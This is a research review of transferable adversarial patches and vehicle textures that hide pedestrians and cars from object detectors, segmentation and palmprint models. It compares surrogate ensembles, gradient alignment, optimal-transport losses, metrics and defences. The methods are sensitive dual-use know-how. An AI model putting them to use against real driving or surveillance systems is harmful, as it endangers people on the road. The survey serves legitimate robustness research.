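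None of these experiments compares AdvAD's rule with min-max. Zhu and colleagues discuss DOEPatch but leave it out of their baselines, and each group tests its weights only against fixed ones. For image classifiers, *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to choose the weights that maximise the attack's loss. A fair comparison for patches would first rescale the detectors' losses, as Cai and colleagues did. A large loss would then indicate a detector that is hard to fool, and results on held-out models would show whether such a detector should get more weight or less.

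## Choosing surrogates that carry over to other architectures (2024 onward)

Reweighting the surrogates helps little if none of them resembles the target. In T-SEA's results, held-out scores varied by as much as 39 points depending on which single surrogate was used. Since 2024, researchers have tested patches across a wider range of architectures, and some have begun to choose surrogates by measuring how much they differ.

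### Where transfer breaks down

Bayer and colleagues trained ten patches on each of their 28 detectors and tested all 280 patches on every detector. All the detectors were YOLO models except the transformer-based RT-DETR group. The paper reports the results only as heat maps of the drop in mAP, which show rankings but no exact figures.

Patches trained on larger models usually transferred better than patches trained on smaller models of the same family. The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were the best surrogates, while YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models were the worst. The pattern was the same on COCO photographs, although all the training images came from INRIA.

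Patch training probably went badly on RT-DETR and YOLO-NAS, so this result is weak evidence that transformers are poor surrogates. A well-optimised patch should be among the strongest against its own surrogate, but patches from most other detectors harmed each of these two models more than its own patches did. Every detector got the same 100 epochs and learning-rate schedule, which may not have suited all of them.

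Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), who are not the T-SEA group, got the opposite result in *AdvSerial* with Deformable DETR, another transformer-based detector. They optimise a clothing texture that hides pedestrians from cameras mounted above the street. The texture covers about 85% of the body, far more than an ordinary patch.

| Surrogate | Test detector | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87% |
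| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 4–30% |
| YOLO models | Deformable DETR | 16–62% |
| Deformable DETR | YOLO models | 74–75% |

Plain white, grey and random textures succeeded in about 6% of cases on Faster R-CNN and 13% to 17% on YOLOv2. The weakest YOLO texture therefore had no adversarial effect on Faster R-CNN. The Deformable DETR texture did far better on YOLOv2 than just covering the object would.

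The figures for Faster R-CNN call for caution because the YOLOv2 texture's success rate was 30% or less in the table but 79% when Huang and colleagues compared their method with others. The two tests were probably the same size, since nearly all the percentages in both correspond to whole numbers of images out of 525, and the paper does not explain the gap. If 79% is right, textures transfer from YOLO models to Faster R-CNN much better than the table suggests, at least for YOLOv2.

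The two studies also differ in too many ways to show whether transformers make good surrogates. Huang and colleagues trained for 1,500 epochs, covered most of the body and tested on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. Bayer and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, used a square patch on the torso and tested on YOLOv7 and later models.

The direction of the asymmetry can also change. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presents a patch that works only while the camera image is blurred in a particular way. An attack counts as a success only if the patch works with the blur and does nothing without it. Faster R-CNN was the easier target in these tests. Patches trained on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 hid objects from it in 64% and 70% of cases, while a patch trained on Faster R-CNN hid them from the two YOLO models in only 43% to 44%. This reading assumes that the rows of the table are the surrogates, as they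 are in the paper's table for classifiers.

Attacks also don't always transfer between detectors with the same family name. With Huang and colleagues' texture, which was made using YOLOv2, YOLOv8n still detected 64% of people, YOLOv10n 67% and YOLOv12n 92%. YOLOv12 relies on attention, the core mechanism of transformers, so it may have less in common with YOLOv2 than its name suggests.

### More surrogates or more varied ones?

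Researchers can expand an ensemble with closely related models or with unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues tested closely related models, using one ensemble of three VGG classifiers and another of three ResNets. The table shows how often each ensemble's patch produced the target class.

| Surrogates | On the surrogates | On the other family | Inception v3 | MobileNetV2 | Mean of five held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
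| VGG-13, VGG-16, VGG-19 | 94–96% | 32–49% | 34% | 33% | 38% |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152 | 91–92% | 26–52% | 52% | 46% | 46% |

Success fell by about half on classifiers outside the surrogates' family. Even so, 38% and 46% are high rates for a chosen target class, since the VGG19 patches in *PatchAttack* almost never transferred. Zhu and colleagues did not test a patch trained on a single classifier, so the gain from adding others of the same family is unknown. The choice of target class may matter more. In their white-box tests on Inception v3, success was above 99% for "traffic light" and 0.04% for "trolleybus", but their transfer test used only one target class.

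In *CAAP*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked palmprint recognition, which identifies people by the lines and ridges of their hands. They used a more varied ensemble of four general-purpose classifiers and three networks designed for palmprints. They trained a patch on six of the seven models and tested it on the seventh, counting any wrong identity as a success. The table compares four kinds of patch, each trained on the same sets of six surrogates.

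| Patch | CCNet | CompNet | CO3Net | Mean of all seven held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic gradient attack | 0.2% | 12% | 14% | 34% |
| CSPA, an earlier cross-shaped patch | 41% | 97% | 97% | 78% |
| CAAP, square | 8% | 61% | 72% | 73% |
| CAAP, cross-shaped | 79% | 99% | 97% | 91% |

The three single-network columns show the palmprint models. When CCNet was held out, the basic attack almost never fooled it, even though the six surrogates included the other two palmprint models. Using varied surrogates, including two close to the target, was therefore not enough by itself.

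Success depended heavily on the patch's shape. CAAP's square and cross have almost the same area (729 and 700 pixels of a 128 by 128 image), but success on CCNet was 8% with the square and 79% with the cross. Liu and colleagues suggest that the cross's long arms intersect more of the palm's lines. This explanation seems plausible for palms but may not apply to pedestrians or cars.

CAAP also has an advantage over ordinary universal patches because a small network adjusts the patch's position, angle, size and brightness for each palm before the test. In the white-box ablation, adding this network alone raised success from 64% to 97% on CCNet and from 36% to 90% on CompNet. Only the pattern is universal, and a printed sticker could not adjust itself this way. The comparison also lacks a plain patch of each shape, so some of the cross's advantage may come from covering more of the important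 lines.

### JMOF: measuring how much surrogates differ

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an ensemble of similar surrogates with a varied one under the same attack, called JMOF. Neither of the previous experiments makes this comparison. JMOF optimises the texture of a whole vehicle, rather than a patch, in a driving simulator, so the texture is visible from every side and has far more room for patterns that suit different detectors.

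JMOF compares two detectors *a* and *b* by the cosine similarity of their gradients:

S(a, b) = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ · ‖g_b‖)

A value of 1 means that both detectors require the same change to the image, 0 means that the changes are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposite.

A greedy procedure then picks the surrogates from a pool of detectors. It starts with the least similar pair, then repeatedly adds the detector whose highest similarity to any detector already chosen is lowest. Suppose A and C are the least similar pair, at 0.1. B has similarities of 0.6 to A and 0.2 to C, and D has 0.3 to A and 0.15 to C. The highest values are 0.6 for B and 0.3 for D, so the procedure adds D rather than B, which would be largely redundant because it resembles A.

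The procedure chose YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet from the real pool. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional network, while Swin-T and ViTDet are transformers. The rest of the pool served as test detectors, but they were not fully held out, because their gradients had influenced the choice of surrogates. Some are also closely related to a surrogate. Swin-S, for instance, is a larger version of Swin-T with the same detection stage.

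Liu and colleagues then varied the ensemble. A texture trained on Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, two very similar detectors, transferred far worse than textures trained on pairs that included YOLOv3, Swin-T or ViTDet. Transfer improved as the ensemble grew from two surrogates to four, but adding a fifth, RTMDet, helped very little. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between RTMDet's gradients and those of the surrogates already in the ensemble.

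These results suggest that the variety of surrogates matters more than their number, but differences in surrogate quality could also explain them. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN may be weak surrogates for this task, so pairing either with a different detector could help partly because that detector is stronger. Scores for each detector alone would show how much of the gain comes from the combination.

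#### Can surrogates be too different?

Liu and colleagues argue that an ensemble works best when its surrogates are moderately dissimilar, because surrogates that are too similar add nothing new and surrogates that are too different produce gradients that cancel out. Their experiments support only the claim about surrogates that are too similar. The greedy procedure always picks the most dissimilar detector available, with no lower limit on similarity, and the resulting ensemble worked well. No experiment shows a more dissimilar ensemble doing worse than a moderately dissimilar one.

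Their evidence for the second half is a test of TACO, an earlier ensemble method for vehicle textures. With very different surrogates, TACO transferred less well than HTCA, which uses only one. But the two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that TACO would have done better with more similar surrogates.

They also found that a texture trained on Swin-T alone fooled convolutional detectors better than one trained on YOLOv3 alone, even though YOLOv3 is convolutional. Swin-T's gradients were more similar than YOLOv3's to those of the other convolutional detectors in the pool. A useful surrogate should therefore resemble many possible targets while differing from the other surrogates. The greedy procedure checks only for differences between surrogates, so it would readily choose a detector that resembles none of the targets.

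### Aligning conflicting gradients

Dissimilar surrogates tend to pull the texture in different directions. JMOF handles this with orthogonal gradient alignment, which it applies separately to each small square of the texture, since two detectors may agree about a car's roof and disagree about its doors. For each square, it puts the detectors' gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix G and computes

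B = √λ̄ · (GᵀG)^(−1/2)

where λ̄ is the average squared length of the gradients. The columns of GB are the new gradients. They are all perpendicular to one another and equally long, and they stay as close to the original directions as this allows. The update is their weighted sum, with more weight for detectors that are still hard to fool.

Suppose a square has only two pixels. The table shows the changes that would most improve the attack on each of two models, before and after alignment, and the equally weighted average of those changes.

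| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3.00, 0.00) | (−0.60, 0.80) | (1.20, 0.40) |
| Aligned | (2.21, 0.35) | (−0.35, 2.21) | (0.93, 1.28) |

The original gradients conflict, with a cosine similarity of −0.6, and model A's is three times as long as model B's. Their average helps the attack on A but hurts the attack on B, because its dot product with B's original gradient is negative: 1.20 × (−0.60) + 0.40 × 0.80 = −0.40. The aligned average has a positive dot product with both original gradients, so a small step in that direction helps against both models.

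Giving both gradients the same length would also have worked here. Scaled to length one, they are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), and their average of (0.2, 0.4) helps against both models. When two gradients have equal lengths and equal weights, alignment changes only the length of their average, not its direction. With three or more models, it can also change the direction. As with the Common Weakness Attack, the evaluation lacks a control ensemble that equalizes gradient lengths without any further alignment.

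In the formula, the aligned gradients are perpendicular and equally long, so the length of their weighted sum depends on the weights and on λ̄, but not on how much the original gradients conflicted. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' further claim that alignment makes the optimisation more cautious by shortening the step where gradients conflict strongly. A plain average is more cautious than alignment, because it does shrink when gradients conflict.

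Square size had a clear effect. The table gives success rates on the detectors outside the ensemble, where success means the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%.

| Size of each square | Convolutional detectors | Transformers | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole texture at once | 71.0% | 73.7% | 1.27 s |
| 64 × 64 pixels | 75.3% | 76.4% | 1.30 s |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 76.0% | 76.8% | 1.42 s |
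| 16 × 16 pixels | 82.1% | 80.0% | 1.89 s |
| 8 × 8 pixels | 82.2% | 79.9% | 5.23 s |

Local alignment gained 11 points on convolutional detectors and 6 on transformers, but took about 50% more time per step. Success on the four surrogates was lower, at 77%, perhaps because the greedy procedure tends to choose unusual detectors that are hard to fool together.

To compare against plain summing, Liu and colleagues trained a texture on two models, Swin-T for object detection and KNet for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The table includes only models outside the ensemble, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

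| Surrogates and method | DINO (detection) | Cascade R-CNN (detection) | SAN (segmentation) | MaskFormer (segmentation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal car | 80.7 | 89.8 | 84.4 | 85.1 |
| Swin-T and KNet, plain sum | 37.4 | 41.2 | 77.6 | 36.6 |
| Swin-T and KNet, aligned | 24.2 | 28.8 | 63.2 | 27.1 |
| Swin-T and YOLOv3, aligned | 16.6 | 21.8 | 80.4 | 54.7 |

Alignment strengthened the attack by 10 to 14 points on each model. However, combining two tasks with different losses favours alignment, because their gradients may differ greatly in length and a plain sum does not correct for this. The aligned version also adjusts its weights during training. In the last row, replacing YOLOv3 with a segmentation model greatly improved transfer to segmentation but weakened the attack on both detectors by about seven points.

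### OmniPatch: a transformer first, then a mixed pair

*OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) attacks segmentation models with a patch that covers 1.9% of a street scene. It uses a transformer surrogate, SegFormer, and a convolutional one, PIDNet-S, and adds them to training one after the other.

Training uses only SegFormer for the first ten epochs. Aggarwal and colleagues expect transformers to be easier to disrupt, because attention lets a small region influence the whole image. For the next ten epochs, training uses both networks and gives more weight to pixels whose predicted probabilities the patch changes most. An extra loss term rewards high cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients. This term steers the patch towards patterns on which the gradients conflict less, whereas JMOF changes conflicting gradients after computing them.

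The table shows intersection over union, averaged over classes and computed between regions instead of boxes. Values are percentages for the four held-out networks, and a lower value means a stronger patch.

| Network | Random patch | Earlier patch, trained on PIDNet-S | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-M | 86.2 | 86.2 | 73.9 |
| PIDNet-L | 90.0 | 89.8 | 75.3 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 64.1 |
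| BiSeNetV2 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 60.4 |

The earlier patch did no more harm than random noise, even on larger versions of its own surrogate. OmniPatch lowered the average across the four networks by about 10 points compared with the random patch. The drop was 12 to 15 points on the two PIDNets and 6 to 8 on the two BiSeNets. The BiSeNets are the better test of transfer because neither surrogate belongs to their family.

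About half of OmniPatch's total effect comes from placing it on or next to poles, the class for which SegFormer's predictions are least certain. The held-out average was 68.4 with this placement and 73.6 with random placement. Removing the gradient-similarity term raised the average to 71.1, weakening the attack by 2.6 points. That term helped most on PIDNet-S, by 4.7 points, and hardly at all on SegFormer.

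Aggarwal and colleagues do not report the patch's scores after the SegFormer stage or a run that trains on both networks from the start, so the contribution of the transformer-only stage is unknown. Their results also do not fit well with the reason for including that stage. Compared with a random patch, OmniPatch lowered SegFormer's score by 6.5 points and PIDNet-S's by 13.5, although SegFormer ran on smaller images. The first-stage loss is meant to concentrate on pixels that SegFormer labels correctly, but the printed formula and settings give those pixels a weight of 0.3 and wrongly labelled pixels a weight of 0.7.

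All four held-out networks are convolutional, so the experiment is evidence that a mixed pair can produce a patch that transfers to other convolutional networks, but it doesn't test transfer to another transformer.

### Matching features instead of crossing a boundary

A patch can also fail to transfer because its loss depends too closely on the surrogate's final output. Part of JMOF's loss acts on the detectors' internal feature maps, where it weakens and evens out the response to the car. Removing that part lowered the success rate from 82% to 69% on convolutional detectors and from 80% to 65% on transformers. These drops were larger than those caused by aligning the whole texture at once instead of in squares.

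In *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch to Leverage Large Scale Attack Transferability*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2024) design an attack on image classifiers that is based entirely on features. A classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and then draws boundaries between classes in the space of those features. The method of Brown and colleagues pushes images across one network's boundary into the target class. But the images may land in a region that no real picture of that class occupies, and another network may draw its boundary elsewhere.

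An existing alternative pulls the features of every patched image towards those of one real picture of the target class. That depends heavily on which picture the attacker picks. In one test with Swin-T as the surrogate, three different pictures gave average success rates of 0.1%, 1.7% and 8.3%. Labarbarie and colleagues match a whole collection of pictures instead. If x₁ to xₙ are the features of *n* patched images and y₁ to yₙ those of *n* real images of the target class, the patch minimises

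W² = min over pairings σ: (1/n) · Σ ‖xᵢ − y_σ(i)‖²

This is the squared Wasserstein distance from optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently. Suppose one feature has values of 1 and 3 for the patched images and 4 and 6 for the real ones. Pairing 1 with 4 and 3 with 6 gives a mean squared difference of (9 + 9)/2 = 9, while the other pairing gives (25 + 1)/2 = 13. The squared distance is the smaller of the two, 9, and it falls to zero when the patched images' values reach 4 and 6. A loss with a single target at 5 would instead force both patched images to the same value, although real images of the class differ.

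Labarbarie and colleagues trained patches for nine target classes on one network at a time, with random rotation, scaling and blur. The patches were 70 to 90 pixels wide and sat beside the main object to avoid covering it. The table gives targeted success averaged over the five families that do not include the surrogate.

| Surrogate family | Brown and colleagues' loss | One target picture | Optimal transport |
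|---|---|---|---|
| Older convolutional networks | 4.9% | 2.3% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-50 with newer training | 5.6% | 1.4% | 7.1% |
| EfficientNet | 12.6% | 4.8% | 11.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.5% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 1.7% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| Swin (transformer) | 1.3% | 6.5% | 15.6% |

A picture of a real object from the target class, pasted in as a control, succeeded in 1.4% of cases on average. Optimal transport helped greatly with Swin, DeiT and ConvNeXt as surrogates, very little with the older networks, and not at all with EfficientNet, so the attacker still needs to choose a good surrogate. Both this method and Brown and colleagues' method took about 20 minutes per patch, so computing time is no obstacle, but the attacker needs many pictures of the target class.

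To check the explanation, Labarbarie and colleagues kept Swin-T's feature extractor and trained a new final layer, which left the features the same but changed the boundaries. Patches designed to cross a boundary lost nearly half of their success, while the optimal transport patches lost almost none.

Transfer was asymmetric here too. Patches from Swin reached 21% on older convolutional networks, while patches from those networks reached only 3% on Swin. The difference between transformers and convolutional networks does not explain this pattern alone, since ConvNeXt is convolutional, yet its patches did much better on Swin (15%) than on the older convolutional networks (3%). Labarbarie and colleagues suggest that recent models resist patches from older ones probably because newer training methods expose them to heavily altered and mixed images.

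They also compared their method with ensembles, adding surrogates one at a time up to three ResNets and a DenseNet. Even with all four, the success rate on ConvNeXt and Swin hardly rose, whereas an optimal transport patch made with only Swin models reached 18% on ConvNeXt. All four surrogates were older convolutional networks, so the test shows that adding similar models does little to help a patch transfer to a different kind of network. An ensemble of different architectures, such as Swin and a ResNet, might have matched or beaten the new loss.

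Their results for adversarially trained surrogates suggest that a well-chosen surrogate can also replace the new loss. With a ResNet-50 and a DeiT trained on attacked images as surrogates, Brown and colleagues' loss averaged 16.7% over the six ordinary families, and optimal transport averaged 16.1%. Both are close to the 15.6% that optimal transport achieved with Swin. But these patches did best on the older convolutional networks, at around 40%, and reached only 3% to 5% on ConvNeXt and Swin. The patches made with Swin reached at least 8% on every ordinary family.

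## Checking the success scores and counting the cost (2024 onward)

Most of the gains described so far were measured as drops in mAP, but Cao and colleagues found that mAP can overstate an attack's success. In some of their photographs, T-SEA's patch lowers mAP to nearly zero even though the detector still puts a box around every person. They proposed a different score, which changes the rank of several patches.

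### How mAP can fall while every person stays detected

mAP counts a box as correct only if its IoU with the true box reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. A patch can therefore lower mAP without hiding anyone. The detector may split a person into several partial boxes, or draw one box around the upper body only. If no box reaches the threshold, the person counts as missed and every partial box counts as a false detection. ASR, as detector papers usually define it, relies on the same threshold and has the same weakness. Cao and colleagues argue that a car would still slow down for half a pedestrian, so such cases should not count as successes.

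The proposed alternative is the practical attack success rate (PASR). Among images in which the detector can find people, PASR is the share with at least one hidden person. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps that person's true box at all.

Suppose an image shows two people, each with a true box 100 pixels wide and 200 high. With patch A, the detector draws two boxes on each person, one of 100 by 80 pixels around the head and chest and one of 100 by 90 around the legs. Each partial box lies inside the true box, so its IoU is its share of the true box's area, which is 0.40 for the upper box and 0.45 for the lower. With patch B, the detector boxes one person correctly and draws nothing on the other.

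| Patch | Average precision | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two partial boxes on each person | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| B: one correct box, one person with no box | 50 | 50% | 100% |

Average precision and ASR favour patch A, which hides nobody. PASR favours patch B.

Cao and colleagues rescored T-SEA and twelve other patches this way. The table shows some of the patches trained on YOLOv2, with scores averaged over the seven other detectors and eight image sets, seven of which are driving scenes. AdvTshirt is the T-shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues, and NAP is a patch designed to look natural.

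| Patch | mAP | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 84 | 16% | 20% |
| AdvPatch | 78 | 21% | 26% |
| AdvTshirt | 70 | 30% | 36% |
| NAP | 70 | 30% | 36% |
| MVPatch | 67 | 32% | 37% |
| DePatch | 65 | 33% | 36% |
| T-SEA | 50 | 42% | 35% |
| Cao and colleagues' patch | 35 | 53% | 46% |

T-SEA's mAP is 15 to 20 points lower than that of the four patches above it, yet it hides someone in no more images than they do. On Faster R-CNN, T-SEA lowers mAP further than AdvPatch does, to 53 rather than 75, but its PASR is also lower, at 26% compared with 32% for AdvPatch and 23% for random noise. Much of T-SEA's transfer to Faster R-CNN in this test therefore seems to be misplaced boxes. On its own surrogate, T-SEA does make people disappear, with a PASR of 67%.

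The patch that Cao and colleagues designed for PASR also shows this reversal. When they trained it on YOLOv4 and tested it on INRIA, it lowered the held-out detectors' mAP slightly more than T-SEA did (to 22, compared with 25) but hid people in fewer images (17%, compared with 23%).

PASR has its own faults. It is stricter about each person but looser about each image, because hiding one person is enough. If a patch hides each person with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, it succeeds on 5% of images with one person and 19% of images with four. This is probably why random noise scores higher on PASR than on ASR, and it makes a control patch as necessary for PASR as for mAP. PASR can also fail to count a success in a crowd, because the box on one pedestrian may touch the true box of a neighbour whom the detector missed. Counting hidden people instead of images would fix the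 looser image test, but not the problem with neighbours.

The safety argument is also untested, because Cao and colleagues did not connect a detector to a braking system. They filmed a person holding a printed patch from a slowly approaching car. The longest unbroken stretch without a detection was 2.3 seconds for their patch, 0.4 seconds for AdvPatch and 0.3 seconds for T-SEA. The test covered only one person on one road, but it is consistent with the PASR results in showing that T-SEA's advantage in mAP need not mean the person goes undetected for longer.

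Lian and colleagues prefer recall to mAP because one minus recall is the share of objects the detector misses. Recall ignores false boxes, which caused most of the fall in mAP in Metzen and colleagues' traffic-light experiment. But recall also depends on the IoU threshold, so patch A in the example would still get a perfect score for hiding people.

### Why published gains are hard to compare

Some averages mix white-box and black-box results. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* reports a mean mAP of 9.9 for the Common Weakness Attack and 31.5 for the averaged pair, over eight detectors that include both surrogates. Without the surrogates, the means are 12.4 and 37.4. Including them makes both patches look stronger and slightly shrinks the gap between them. In other cases it could create a gap, because if a patch were trained on five of the eight test detectors,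 more than half of the scores in its average would be white-box.

Much of the evidence also comes from INRIA, whose test set has 288 images. At that size, a per-image success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points. Comparing two patches on the same images reduces this error but doesn't show whether either patch works on other kinds of image. For example, Cao and colleagues' patch from YOLOv3 left held-out detectors at 23 mAP on INRIA but 44 on driving scenes.

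The eight detectors that Huang and colleagues chose for T-SEA, and that several later papers reused, date from 2015 to 2020. Reusing them makes papers easier to compare, but it also means that researchers have been developing new methods against the same few test models for years.

Patch size also varies, and a small difference in the stated scale can mean a large difference in area. Bayer and colleagues (2026) set the side of the patch to 50% of the shorter side of the person's box, and also tested 25% and 75%. On a box 100 pixels wide and 250 high, patches at 25%, 50% and 75% cover 2.5%, 10% and 22.5% of the box. A method tested only at the largest size could look better than a rival tested at the smallest just because its patch is bigger.

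Another fault is tuning on the test models. Cao and colleagues tested padding probabilities from 0 to 1 for their training images and kept the value that gave the best transfer overall. The detectors and images used to make that choice are no longer fully held out. Tan and colleagues may have done the same when they set how fast DOEPatch updates its weights.

Few papers repeat their training with different random seeds. Bayer and colleagues do better than most by training four separate validation patches per setting, although they fix the evaluation seed. When other groups rerun a method, their results differ from the original results by far more than a change of seed would usually cause. For example, T-SEA's patches transferred much less well when Cao and colleagues reran it.

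### Does transfer hold on newer detectors?

In January 2026, Bayer and colleagues tested patches made with YOLOv10b on 21 detectors from the YOLOv9, v10, v11 and v12 series. They trained the patches in rounds. They made a first-order patch against an ordinary detector, retrained the detector on images containing that patch, made a second-order patch against the retrained detector, and so on.

They conclude that the patches also affect other detectors. When each round of retraining used only the newest patches, second-order patches degraded the 21 ordinary detectors significantly more than first-order patches did, but later orders gradually weakened. The paper shows these results in bar charts without exact figures. All 21 detectors are YOLO models trained on the same data as the surrogate, so the test gives little evidence about unrelated architectures.

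Cao and colleagues added one transformer and two recent YOLO models to their tests. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, T-SEA's PASR was 33% on RT-DETRv2, 32% on YOLOv8 and 40% on YOLO11. The mean was 35%, the same as on the seven older held-out detectors. The newer detectors were therefore not clearly more resistant, but without a random-noise score for these three, it is uncertain how much the patch's pattern contributed to the PASR.

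Lian and colleagues got weaker results from a driving simulator, where they could keep the weather, distance and camera angle identical for every attack. They tested 13 attacks on person detection against 48 detectors, with 7,200 images per attack. Most attacks reduced recall by less than 20%, but some attacks on vehicles, which cover the object from all sides, reduced it by more than 70%.

They attribute the gap from the original papers' results partly to newer detectors and partly to harder conditions. The harder conditions may matter more for people, because the camera circles the person and a flat patch made for frontal views would often be hard to see. The benchmark shows that published patches are fragile, but it does not measure transfer between models separately.

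### Adversarially trained models

The most systematic evidence here concerns faint perturbations of whole images rather than patches. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested transferred and query-based attacks on ImageNet classifiers, changing each pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best transfer attack succeeded about 90% of the time on an ordinary ResNet-50, but no attack that relied on transfer alone exceeded 3% on an adversarially trained one.

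Running input diversity for five times as many iterations barely raised its success rate on the robust model, from 12% to 14%, in a test that apparently allowed larger perturbations.

A robust surrogate helped more, raising success on robust targets by about six percentage points on average, but it lowered success on an ordinary target by 35 points. The Common Weakness Attack had reached 77% success on adversarially trained classifiers with two robust surrogates in its ensemble, but its limit on pixel changes was four times as large.

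These results may not carry over to patches, whose pixels can take any value. Bayer and colleagues found that retrained detectors resisted first-order patches better than ordinary detectors did, but new patches optimised against the retrained detectors still worked. In the simplest setup, patches lowered average precision by a mean of 10 points more than grey squares did across all combinations of patch and detector, and by at most 16 points more.

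Against white-box attacks, training on all earlier patches rather than only the latest made the detectors more robust, but accuracy recovered only partly. The transfer results for patches suggest the opposite of *RobustBlack*, since patches from a detector hardened once did better on ordinary detectors. However, the two kinds of hardening differ, and Bayer and colleagues hardened their detector specifically against patches.

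### Defences that find and remove patches

Other defences clean the image before passing it to an unmodified detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven defences. SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained to locate patches. PAD searches for regions that differ from their surroundings, and NutNet masks regions that a network trained on clean images cannot reconstruct.

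The table gives average precision for "person", so higher figures mean a better defence. GNAP and DM-NAP are patches that look like pictures of dogs.

| Patch | No defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 52.4 | 68.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| GNAP | 73.5 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP | 71.2 | 71.4 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 81.3 |

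The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* gives an average of 92.7 for the benchmark's eleven detectors without patches. The best defences therefore undo most of T-SEA's effect.

Each patch in this benchmark attacks the detector it was trained on. The results should still be informative about transferred patches, because these four defences examine the image and do not depend on which detector follows. In a harder test, where the attacker knows the defence, attacks easily bypassed SAC. PAD held up well but takes about 30 seconds per image.

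Defences can overfit too. Detectors defended by SAC had an average precision of 4 against AdvCloak, the patch by Wu and colleagues. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a larger collection of patches that did not include AdvCloak, average precision rose to 71.

Cao and colleagues found that PAD gave much weaker protection on driving scenes. It lowered their patch's PASR from 23% to 18% on INRIA but raised it from 38% to 51% on KITTI, a driving dataset. PAD sometimes masks the wrong part of the picture, so it may have hidden pedestrians itself. Running PAD on unpatched driving images would have tested this.

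NAPGuard's accuracy at locating the patch fell from 99 on INRIA to between 43 and 58 on four driving datasets. This drop suggests weaker protection but is not a direct measure of it, because Zheng and colleagues found that the defence that located patches best did not restore detection best.

### Counting gradient passes

A simple formula makes the computing cost of the training methods comparable:

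gradient passes = updates × surrogates × sampled transformations × inner steps

A gradient pass is one forward and backward run of one batch through one model. T-SEA trains on 614 images in batches of eight, or 77 batches per epoch, so 1,000 epochs take 77,000 updates. The table applies this schedule to other methods for illustration. Each image gets one random transformation, so the transformation factor is 1 throughout.

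| Method | Surrogates | Inner steps | Gradient passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 | 1 | 77,000 |
| Loss ensemble | 2 | 1 | 154,000 |
| Common Weakness Attack | 2 | 2 | 308,000 |
| Rehearsed transfer | 4 | 4 on average | 1,232,000 |

The Common Weakness Attack counts as two inner steps because it computes each surrogate's gradient twice per update. The last row assumes five temporary steps on three detectors and one correcting step on a fourth, or 16 passes per update. Averaging over ten transformations per image would multiply the number of passes in any row by ten. Min-max weighting adds almost no computation.

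The formula treats all passes as equal, but a large detector needs more computation per pass than a small one, and T-SEA also needs an extra forward pass to find the people. Image size matters even more. A 1,920 by 1,920 image has about 21 times as many pixels as a 416 by 416 one, and a convolutional network's computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. If the detector processes the padded images of Cao and colleagues at full size, padding half of the training images makes training take about 11 times as much computation as T-SEA's for the same 1,000 epochs.

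### Memory and running time

Memory use depends mainly on the intermediate results kept for the backward pass, which grow with batch size and image size. A loss ensemble does not have to keep these for all surrogates at once, because its gradient is the average of the surrogates' separate gradients. The optimiser can process one model, store its gradient and free the memory before starting the next.

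With one graphics card per surrogate, a loss ensemble of two can take about as long as a single detector. The Common Weakness Attack gains less from the second card because each small step in its sequence starts where the previous one ended. With two surrogates, each update needs three successive passes instead of one.

Bayer and colleagues report that training a patch for 150 epochs on INRIA takes about 3.5 hours on an Nvidia RTX 4090. At that speed, 1,000 epochs on a single card would take 23 hours with one detector, 47 with a loss ensemble of two, and 93 with the Common Weakness Attack. These estimates are rough because Bayer and colleagues describe their procedure as slow and other detectors run at different speeds.

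### What size, smoothness and natural appearance cost

Transfer also requires a larger patch. Brown and colleagues needed a much larger patch to fool unseen networks than to fool a single known one. Larger patches are easier to notice, and Zheng and colleagues found that defences locate them more reliably. But the defences restored detection less well for large patches, perhaps because masking a large patch also covers more of the person.

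A patch occupies fewer pixels when it is farther from the camera. In physical tests by Zheng and colleagues, average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to nine metres.

It is less clear how much smoothness weakens a patch. Cao and colleagues and Bayer and colleagues both include a smoothness term, but neither group compares different weights for it. Zheng and colleagues report that patches weaken when attackers suppress the dense detail that the Jedi defence detects. This suggests that plainer patterns are weaker, but it does not show how much the ordinary smoothness term reduces a patch's effect.

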